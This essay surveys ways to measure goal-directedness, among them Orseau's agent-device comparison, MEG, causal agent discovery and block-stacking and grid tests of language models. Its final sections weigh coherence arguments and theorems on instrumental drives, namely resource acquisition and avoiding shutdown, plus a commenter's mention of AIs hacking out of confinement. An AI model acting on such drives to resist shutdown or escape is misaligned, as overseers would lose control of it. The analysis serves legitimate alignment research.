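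Tugby doubts that plasticity and persistence are enough to define goals. One problem is that systems can fail to reach their goals, and another is that several goals can fit the same behaviour. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears, we might say that it wants a mouse because it would have chased one, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream. Adding more conditions about what the cat would have done leads to further counterexamples. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property of the system that explains what it would do in other circumstances.

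If so, beating a mechanical account is evidence that a system has a goal, but it isn't what having a goal consists in. Okasha similarly separates what makes a process goal-directed from how we can tell that it is. He thinks the most promising candidate for what makes it so is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. Dennett would say that there is no further fact to look for. We can use the comparison to judge a particular system on either view, but if goals are inner states, examining the system's internals could overturn that judgment.

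### Whose comparison is it?

Whether the goal account of the thermostat gave a predictive gain depended on the observer, and one could suspect the same of every system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework someone uses to model it. On their view, if several goal accounts predict successfully in their own contexts, they are equally valid, and no measurement can pick out the true one.

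Their best argument concerns how finely we specify a goal. We can always add another condition, and the behaviour we have seen will often fit both versions. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want the cheese now, or want to claim it now and eat it later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

They also don't expect looking inside a system to settle the matter, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that a difference in what systems have learned to do can be hard to read from their weights. It is weak evidence about goals, since sorting points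 into two groups is hardly a goal, and a better classifier might have succeeded.

Dennett had already answered the general charge. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works if we do is an objective fact. If two goal accounts are about equally good and better than any others, that tie is an objective fact too. It is also a fact that the goal account helps householders predict their thermostats, and an engineer can agree that it does. The verdict is relative, but we can make it precise by saying whose methods the goal account has to beat.

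Unification depends less on the observer. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that, on Bennett's view, an animal could stop counting as having beliefs and desires because we had discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that it matters whether such a mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. If we don't know about the mechanism, we may wrongly attribute goals to the animal.

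The problem of specifying goals is harder to dismiss. Dennett borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two completely different readings will both make sense. This argument works better against wild alternatives, such as a mouse that hates cheese and plans badly, than against close ones. "Wants cheese" and "wants cheese before midnight" can predict the same behavior as long as we only watch the mouse in the daytime.

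Bennett offers a way to choose between some similar goal attributions. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. It may want the others to climb trees, or to believe that there is a leopard. If it also cries when they are all visibly in trees already, "wants them to climb" no longer covers the evidence. But "wants them to be in trees" does, and it doesn't credit the monkey with any thoughts about beliefs. Bennett would choose the least sophisticated goal that covers all the cases. This relies on Morgan's Canon, the principle that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one fits equally well. He doesn't defend the principle or define "higher".

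So the observer's choices matter much more for which goal a system has than for whether it has one. If a mouse reaches the cheese from every corner of a maze and finds a new path when we block the old one, random wandering doesn't explain its behavior, whichever cheese-related goal we attribute to it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools, provided people state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings.

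### The comparison and the four checks

The comparative criterion excludes some behaviour, as long as a tie counts as a win for the mechanical account. An indicator utility always ties with the policy it copies, so this rule excludes it. The rule also excludes the robot that always twitches left, because "it wants to move left" adds nothing to "it moves left".

Some writers on AI alignment hold both that only some utility functions can count as goals and that a goal account should predict a system better the more goal-directed the system is. Comparing the goal account with a mechanical one already rules out indicator utilities, so the restriction adds less than one might expect. It could still help to choose between goals that explain the behaviour equally well.

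On the second check, the criterion keeps the song, the thousand-year book and the watchman's round, because it places no limit on what a goal may be about. A watchman who finds a door locked will look for another way in, which a fixed list of movements wouldn't predict. But MSM fails, because "Move unless you are at B" already covers all three cities with one simple rule, leaving nothing for the goal to unify. The goal doesn't help with prediction either. An observer who sees the system go from C to A to B can't yet tell it from MMM, which circles forever, and once the system has stayed at B there is nothing left to predict. The goal is much more useful for the van that drives to its depot from any of 4,096 junctions. After watching it from a few dozen junctions, an observer who has a map and knows the depot can predict its turns at the others.

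We generally accept an explanation because of how much it explains, and the criterion applies the same standard to goals. This reason doesn't depend on the cases of twitching robots and lecterns. The rule about ties has a weaker basis, since it rests on something like Morgan's Canon.

Splitting city B into "B on arrival" and "B after a stay" changes no predictions, so it can't create or remove a predictive gain. It doesn't affect unification either, unless the system itself can detect the difference. But redescribing the machine can change the verdict. The chess program's moves meet the unity condition if we describe only the positions it receives and the moves it makes, but not if we call its search routine one mechanism.

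## Scoring a goal account against its rivals

We can compare two accounts of a system by the probabilities they gave to what the system then did. If a goal account gave the observed behaviour a probability of 1/2 and a rival gave it 1/10, the evidence favours the goal account by a factor of five.

1. List the candidate goals, and give each a weight according to how likely it seemed before anyone watched the system.
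2. Do the same for the rival, for example by listing the mechanical rules the system might follow.
3. Work out what each goal and each rule predicts.
4. Watch the system, then divide the probability the goal account gave to its behaviour by the probability the rival gave.
5. Change the situation so that the two accounts predict different things, and score them again.

As with a list of outcomes, both lists must come before the observations.

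### The three cities with numbers

Suppose an observer has seen what a system on the ring road does at every city. The system stays at A and moves on from B and C, which is the policy SMM.

On the goal account, the system wants to be at A, at B or at C, with each goal equally likely. Each goal predicts exactly one policy (judging by long-run averages), so the probability of SMM is 1/3. On the rival account, the system follows one of the eight possible tables of choices, all equally likely, so the probability of SMM is 1/8. SMM is therefore 8/3, or about 2.7, times as likely on the goal account as on its rival. An observer who started with even odds should now give the goal account a probability of 8/11, or about 73%.

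That is weak evidence, because there were only three choices to observe. With n cities there are n goals of this kind and 2ⁿ tables, so the ratio of tables to goals is 2ⁿ/n. For 16 cities it is 65,536/16 = 4,096.

The goal account gives the other five policies on the small ring a probability of zero, which is too strict if the system can slip and do the wrong thing at a city. If the system slips at each city with probability 1/10, the ratio for SMM falls to about 2, and the ratio for circling (MMM) rises from 0 to about 0.65. The observer could also add "keep circling" to the list of goals. Each of the four goals then has a weight of 1/4, and SMM and MMM both get a ratio of 2 if the system never slips. A night watchman's patrol can therefore count as a goal, but every extra goal lowers the ratios for policies that serve the other goals.

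If the observer admits all eight history utilities, one built from each policy, and weights them equally, the goal account gives every policy a probability of 1/8. The tables make the same predictions, so the ratio is 1 whatever the system does. No rule forbids these utility functions, but a goal account that includes them all with equal weight can never beat the tables.

### Stopping at the lamp

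The eight tables are an easy rival to beat, since few of them follow any pattern. Suppose each city has a lamp, and only the lamp at A is lit. The goal "be where the lamp is lit" and the mechanical rule "stop where the lamp is lit, and otherwise move on" both predict SMM with certainty, so the ratio is 1. Lighting the lamp at B instead doesn't distinguish them, because both then predict MSM.

The two accounts can make different predictions when the road layout changes. Suppose builders add a second road out of C, to the left of the old one, that leads to a dead end. The mechanical rule now has to specify a road, so let it be "take the leftmost road", which fits everything the system has done so far. This rule predicts that the system will drive into the dead end, while the goal account predicts that it will take the right-hand road to A, provided it knows the map.

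If the system turns right, "take the rightmost road" still fits, so the next test should put the dead end on the right. A rival account on which the system picks roads at random predicts each turn correctly half the time. If the system heads for the lamp at all ten forks, the evidence favors the goal account over that rival by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. If the system drives into the dead end, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may want to reach the lamp but not know that the road has changed.

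### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device is a function from everything that has happened so far to a probability for each output. An agent is a system that more or less maximises a utility function in its environment. Each account is a weighted mixture of all the systems of its kind:

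M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ w_d · d(outputs | inputs), summed over devices d

M_g(outputs | inputs) = Σ w_u · π_u(outputs | inputs), summed over utility functions u

Here π_u is the policy of an agent with utility function u. It takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so even a clumsy system can count as an agent. If the two accounts start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

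P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The 8/11 for the ring comes from the same formula, with M_g = 1/3 and M_d = 1/8.

The test used a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The goal account had four candidate goals, one for each balloon. Each device chose a move based only on the system's last move and the kind of square in front of it. These two inputs have 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) deterministic devices, and the mixture also allowed for random errors. The table shows −ln of the probability that each account assigned to the behaviour. Lower scores are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring account by about 2.7.

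| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Favoured account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

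The direct route favours the agent account by about 940 to 1, and the inefficient route by almost 100,000 to 1. The inefficient route is stronger evidence because it was longer and still tended towards the balloon.

For the system that changed its mind, Orseau and colleagues used a mixture in which an agent may switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without goal switching, the agent account scored 92.14 and lost to the device account. So the verdict can depend on whether the observer thought to include agents that change their goals.

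For the random walk, the method gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, but this figure is misleading because the probabilities of the two accounts must add up to 1 even when neither is any good. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which beats both accounts, so pure chance is worth scoring as well.

The device account was also at a disadvantage, because the agents in the mixture knew the whole map while the devices could detect only what was directly in front of them. A device that could sense the direction of the magenta balloon would have been a much stronger rival on the direct route.

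To avoid hand-picked lists, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every computable device and giving more weight to those with short programs. But one can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length, so the goal account's lead can never exceed the penalty for that program's length. They also consider penalizing devices for running time as well as length, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent account's planning time isn't penalized. They propose to compensate by doubling the penalty for the length of a utility function. That would help, though it is hard to see why doubling should be the right amount.

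They place the thermostat on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

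### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as the rival. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random.

To predict anything from a utility function, we need to know how well the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues cover every level of skill with a set of policies. For each level of expected utility that is possible in the environment, the set contains the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) If the system makes a single choice, these policies have the form

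P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β expresses how reliably the system picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. A negative β describes a system that favours bad actions. The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = the maximum, over policies q in the set, of E_π[ Σ ( ln q(action | observation) − ln(1/k) ) ],

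where the sum runs over the system's decisions and k is the number of actions available at each. The last term is the uniform baseline, the score of someone who gives every action the same probability.

Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could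 give such a mouse a negative score instead.

Often nobody knows which utility function to try. The observer then chooses some target variables, scores every utility function over them, and takes the highest score. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. So if the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to consider: one that assigns higher utility to getting it, one that assigns higher utility to not getting it, and one that assigns the same utility to both.

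MEG combines both repairs, since the choice of target variables is a domain restriction. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG needs this restriction. If the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that an indicator utility fits every policy. They therefore think it would tell us little to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They propose leaving actions out of the targets, for instance by using only states, and mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative. A system always scores zero for a target it can't affect.

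The ring shows how MEG differs from the earlier calculation. If we count one choice at each city, the goal of being at A predicts SMM perfectly, and the score is 3 ln 2 = ln 8, a lead of 8 to 1 over chance. The earlier ratio was only 8/3 because the goal account spread its probability over three goals. MEG uses the best-fitting goal, with no penalty for selecting it after the choices are known, so a larger class of utility functions can raise the score but never lower it.

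MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions can affect an end only through certain means, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. For example, a system directed at next week's state of the world must also be directed at tomorrow's. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but we can't tell from a high score which of the two the system ultimately wants.

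Their experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which wind sometimes blows the system towards a cliff. The system gets 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. They scored each policy against this known reward and against the best utility function over states that a small neural network could find.

The first test used policies made worse by adding random moves. With a random move on about one step in ten, the known reward used to make the policies scored 2.4, and the best-fitting utility function scored 26.1. With random moves on half the steps, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The fitted function therefore predicted the policies far better than the known reward did. One likely reason is that in MEG's model, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, while these policies made large and small mistakes equally often.

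In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction and scored the optimal policy for each size. For the known reward, the score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. A larger goal is easier to reach, and success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it. For the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because each policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those squares in particular were its goal.

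### Chance is an easy rival

A goal account can beat the uniform baseline without beating a mechanical account. Suppose a thermostat turns the boiler on below 68 degrees and off above. If we check it 100 times and the goal of keeping the room near 68 predicts it correctly each time, the goal account beats the uniform baseline by 100 × ln 2, or about 69. That is overwhelming evidence that the thermostat doesn't act at random. But a description of its switch predicts the same 100 readings, so the goal account has no lead over the mechanical one.

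The same is true of the system that stops at the lamp. An account that captures a regularity in behaviour beats chance, whether or not it mentions a goal. A MEG score can therefore rule out luck, but to rule out a simple mechanism we have to write the mechanism down and score it too. Orseau and colleagues did this for the system that turned at walls. Once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", "it wants to avoid walls" is no longer an appealing description of the system's behaviour.

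MEG is also a sum over decisions, so it tends to grow with the length of the task. A system that scores 20 over 100 decisions may be much less predictable from its goal than one that scores 5 over 10. Dividing by the number of decisions makes systems easier to compare, while the total measures the strength of the evidence.

### Goals that a system pursues badly

A goal can predict a system's behaviour poorly just because the system is bad at reaching it. In the essay *Goal-directedness*, Rogers describes a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "The wasp wants sugar" explains its behaviour fairly well, but "the wasp wants to be in the trap" scores better, because that is where it ends up. If a chess player loses most of its games, "it is trying to lose" may predict the results better than "it is trying to win".

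Scoring only the results causes part of the trouble. A player that wanted to lose would give away its queen in the opening, whereas a weak player that wants to win usually tries to keep it, so predicting individual moves can separate the two goals. For the wasp, we can change the situation by putting some sugar outside the trap.

The methods above already make some allowance for incompetence, through ε in one case and β in the other. But both treat mistakes as noise, and real mistakes often follow a pattern. A player that looks only two moves ahead will miss a threat three moves away every time. Rogers therefore adds constraints to the goal account, so that it can predict which mistakes a system makes:

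- Imperfect reasoning: a chess program can examine only so many positions before it moves.
- Limited knowledge: a player of liar's dice can't see the other players' dice.
- Inaccurate beliefs: a chess program may treat its two knights as different pieces, and so fail to recognise a winning position that it has in its memory.

Limits of this kind can make odd behaviour look sensible. Suppose an animal can't tell poisonous berries, worth −100 to it, from nutritious ones, worth +2. If more than one berry in 51 is poisonous, the average value of a berry is negative and the animal does best to avoid them all. An observer who can tell the berries apart will see it pass up good food.

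Constraints also make a goal account more flexible, and with a free choice of false beliefs it could fit any behaviour. Rogers treats the difference between the real world and the system's representation of it as part of the explanation's complexity, so an elaborate delusion counts against the account. Checking a constraint separately is better still. Someone with access to a chess program can measure how many positions it examines per move, instead of choosing a number that fits its losses.

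### Changing what the actions do

We may learn little about one setting from scores in another. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if their first moves differ, because they then spend their time in different parts of the environment.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise a related objection to the method of Orseau and colleagues. A method that considers only what a system actually does may count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock is then perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water. They also object that when only a few behaviours are possible, as on the ring, no goal can shorten the description of a policy.

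They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with another mouse, which starts in the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. It slips and goes the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. Left becomes the better choice if the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, or if the cheese's odds stay the same but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that wants cheese should adapt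 to either change once it has had enough trials to notice it, while a mouse with a fixed habit of going right will keep going right.

The formal version is a procedure for drawing causal diagrams. The experimenter changes how one part of the system works, such as the iciness, and draws an arrow if the mouse's policy changes in response. A shorter account by the same team, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), explains how the experimenter can also separate means from ends, a distinction that MEG can miss. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

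Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it doesn't adapt. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the new heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They reach a similar verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

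The test requires more than observation, and it gives the right result for the rock. But passing it once is not conclusive. An engineer could add a sensor that reverses the thermostat's switch whenever the room gets colder after the heater comes on. This thermostat would adapt to the rewired heater, although its new rule is about as mechanical as the old one. A list of such additions is much less likely to explain a system that adapts to many changes nobody prepared it for.

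MacDermott and colleagues, who built on this work (MacDermott and Everitt contributed to both), also object that someone has to label certain variables in the diagram as "mechanisms", and that the same situation counts as containing an agent only if those labels are added. They also criticise the test for giving only a yes or a no, whereas MEG gives a degree. But they concede that the adaptation test may be better at separating a system's true goals from goals that merely happen to fit in familiar conditions, and they suggest computing MEG after such interventions as well, which would automate the fifth step.

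### Measurements on language models

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random from all possible policies. The second picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that does well by it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second procedure is more likely than the first to produce it. On the ring, with rewards for cities and policies judged by long-run average reward, the ratio of the second probability to the first for SMM is again (1/3)/(1/8) = 8/3. For a more demanding comparison, they use sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, because a system has to look further ahead to earn them.

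In small random environments, a simple classifier could tell reward-seeking policies from random ones to some extent. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Reward-seeking policies stayed put less often and reached more states.

Xu and Rivera then moved to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems with either dense feedback, on every word fragment of an answer, or sparse feedback, on only one fragment chosen at random. A classifier using the models' internal activations could distinguish the two kinds of copy, even when the models had been fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The rival here is a model trained with dense feedback, so the result shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, which falls well short of showing that a model has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises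 attempts to find goals in a model's internal states, and singles out the assumption that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took up the competence problem. (Rohin Shah is one of the co-authors.) They measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has in pursuit of a goal it has been given:

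GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high, a model could reach 18 cm if it made full use of its abilities, and it builds one 17 cm high. Its score is 2/3. A weak model that does its best scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

Everitt and colleagues estimated how well each model would do on a task if it fully used its abilities. They tested the model on the parts of the task separately, then simulated its result if it performed each part equally well within the whole task. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest of three to five blocks and stack them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant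 text.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but didn't. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring them to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just block stacking.

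The baseline is again random choice, the ceiling is based on the model's ability, and no mechanical rival is scored. The score presupposes that the model has the goal given in the prompt and measures how much effort the model puts into it. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model was pursuing something else. It could equally reflect a habit of moving on once the model has one usable measurement, and the experiment doesn't compare these explanations.

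In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the grids that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate, one move at a time, to reach a goal square. They compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But they found no significant difference when they reflected, rotated or transposed a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. So a preference for certain directions or familiar layouts doesn't explain the model's success.

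The experiments with a key are more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key left in place, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs that gap could easily be chance.

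Arghal and colleagues used an optimal policy as their standard and the keyless grid as a control, so they didn't score a mechanical rival either, but their results suggest one. "Go to the goal square" predicts most of the moves but doesn't explain picking up a useless key. A learned habit of collecting keys would explain it, and so would a second goal of having them. One could try to distinguish the habit from the second goal by putting the key behind an obstacle or telling the model that the key is worthless.

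They also trained classifiers to read the model's surroundings and plans from its activations. This recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves mostly agreed with this map. The activations contained more about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may therefore make sense on the model's internal map. An observer can use that map to check for a false belief without inferring the belief from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

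## What each approach lets an argument about AI risk conclude

Some arguments for AI risk start from utility functions, so it matters what we learn from being told that a system has one. In a discussion of an essay that AI Impacts published in 2021, Shah wrote out the argument he used to hear and had wanted to refute. With the steps divided slightly differently, it runs:

1. Highly capable systems will be coherent, meaning that their preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
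2. A coherent system maximises expected utility.
3. A system that maximises expected utility pursues instrumental subgoals, which are things useful for very many final goals, such as resources and continued operation.
4. A superintelligent system that pursues such subgoals is dangerous.

"Maximises expected utility" means different things in steps 2 and 3. In step 2, it means that some utility function fits the system, which is always true because an indicator utility fits any system. In step 3, it means that the system chooses its actions to bring about results that resources would help it achieve. The twitching robot is a maximiser only in the first sense, so it has no use for extra resources such as a bigger battery.

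*The Basic AI Drives*, the classic source for step 3, defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that this definition assumes what the argument needs to prove. The post makes a similar point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a small error might give a 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The error becomes serious when the function is wrong about something broad, such as whether people want their experiences to reflect reality. A function that can be wrong in that way already describes a goal.

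Shah imagines a system that predicts the future very accurately and knows how to change it, but whose predictions have no effect on what it does. This is a possible counterexample to the reply that an intelligent system must have goals. Nobody would build such a system, but the four steps include no premise about what people would build.

The table shows what happens to each step under the two repairs.

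| Step | Any utility function allowed | Only utilities over outcomes, fixed beforehand | Goal account must beat a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems are coherent | True of any behaviour | A real claim that could be false | Not needed |
| 2. Coherent systems maximise expected utility | True for some utility function | Follows from the axioms | Replaced by evidence for a particular goal |
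| 3. Maximisers seek instrumental subgoals | Does not follow | Holds for many goals, if resources help | Holds if the goal reaches far enough |
| 4. This is dangerous | Needs its own argument | Needs its own argument | Needs its own argument |

Step 4 always needs its own argument because danger also depends on how capable the system is and how far its goals differ from ours.

### When resources are worth having

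Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned Omohundro's thesis into theorems. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that these theorems are about acquiring resources and not directly about shutdown. They show that an agent will take resources even from parts of the world it otherwise doesn't care about, provided it can get more out of them than it uses in the process and the surplus helps with something its utility function values.

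Suppose a delivery van can spend one litre of fuel to fetch a ten-litre can. If every litre lets it deliver another parcel, a van whose utility function rewards deliveries will fetch the can. If there is only one parcel and the tank already holds enough fuel to deliver it, the net gain of nine litres is worthless to the van. A van whose utility function rewards only the exact movements it makes has no reason to fetch the can, unless fetching it is one of those movements. So the theorem can support step 3 only for a system whose utilities already concern something that fuel can change.

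Alex Turner and colleagues asked instead what is true of most goals. They proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. The idea behind the proof is that when a large set of options contains a copy of a small set, relabelling the options turns every reward function that favours the small set into at least one that favours the large set.

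Turner also found that this tendency depends on what the utilities range over. It appears with observation histories, which record only what the system observes, but can disappear with action-observation histories, which also record what the system does.

A robot enters either a bare room or a workshop, then pulls one of three levers. In the workshop, each lever turns on a different lamp, which is red, green or blue. In the bare room, the levers are disconnected, so everything stays dark. Suppose every strict ranking of the possible histories is equally likely.

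| What the utility function ranks | Histories in the bare room | Histories in the workshop | Rankings with a workshop history on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 1 | 3 | 18 of 24 |
| Actions and observations | 3 | 3 | 360 of 720 |

If utilities range only over observations, the robot goes to the workshop under three-quarters of the rankings, and with 99 levers it would do so under 99% of them. If utilities also range over actions, pulling the left lever in the dark is a different history from pulling the right one, and the workshop loses its advantage. Shah's construction uses these utilities over action-observation histories. They make step 2 true of everything, but counting rankings then doesn't support step 3.

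We can apply this to shutdown by treating being switched off as the bare room, if we assume that a switched-off robot still has three actions, none of which does anything. If it has no actions, there is only one history of being off, and staying on has the advantage again, even when actions count. The contrast between the two domains therefore depends partly on whether we model a switched-off robot as having actions.

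A larger difficulty is what "most" means, because nobody will choose an AI's goals by picking a ranking at random. Clark reports an objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who thinks that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. Gallow finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards keeping more choices open, but would give no better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival. Turner himself has warned that trained systems need not optimise the reward used to train them. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar moved the argument closer to practice by considering only goals compatible with an agent's training. They argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is still a proof about assumed goals rather than an observation of trained systems.

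### Training on results

The debate was still going in 2026 in the comments under Shah's post, where one commenter thought that the objection from histories missed how the original argument works. In the commenter's view, training that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, just as natural selection penalises animals that waste energy. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove it. As evidence, the commenter pointed to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and thought that AIs with such preferences would have been too incoherent to hack their way out of confinement.

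The reply was that the argument has two parts. The first is a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the second is the claim that a highly competent agent to which outcomes matter will pursue dangerous instrumental subgoals. On this reading, Shah said only that the argument needs the first part. Training on results is a good way to supply it, especially now that companies train models with automatic checks of whether an answer is right. But that is a premise about training, and it doesn't follow from coherence.

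The ring road shows what such a premise adds. Suppose a trainer gives a system 1 for every step it spends at B and subtracts 0.1 for every move. In the long run, MSM averages 1 per step because it goes to B and stays there. MMM circles forever, so it is at B a third of the time and loses 0.1 on every step, averaging ⅓ − 0.1, or about 0.23. A training process that favours higher scores will soon get rid of circling, even though circling could maximise a utility function over histories.

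But the effect of training depends on what the trainer grades. A trainer who rewards completed rounds, as a security firm might, would strengthen the habit of circling. And if the system likes to sound its horn whenever it reaches B, and doing so doesn't affect the results above, training on those results will leave that preference alone. So the first commenter is right that training can remove wasteful preferences over histories, but it need not remove harmless ones or leave the system caring only about outcomes.

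Another participant thought Shah's title was false and had misled many people, although the post makes a sound point. Systems trained to maximise reward are a good enough basis for the risk argument, and Shah doesn't deny that such systems may behave in a goal-directed way. Someone else defended the title, arguing that if an agent is doing as well as possible by its own preferences, it is odd to call it incoherent because those preferences aren't about outcomes. Defining coherence as effectiveness at bringing about future outcomes does imply goal-directedness, but mostly because the definition already contains it.

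The two sides agree on most of what matters for risk. Both expect training to produce AIs that care about outcomes, and the participant who insisted on the two-part argument expects powerful AIs to care about almost nothing else. But that participant thinks the lack of a proof matters, because it leaves designers some room to build something different.

### A pressure towards coherence

Writing for AI Impacts in 2021, Katja Grace argued that we can learn something about behaviour from coherence arguments even if they rule none of it out, as long as they make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. Part of the disagreement was over the wording of Shah's title. In the comments, Rob Bensinger suggested replacing "imply" with "entail", because Shah was making a point about logic and "imply" can mean "make probable" in everyday speech.

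Grace's main objection is that behaviour can look coherent from outside even when the system's actual preferences conflict. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily talking. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but only the second couple have a reason to change something, and we expect their car to move eventually.

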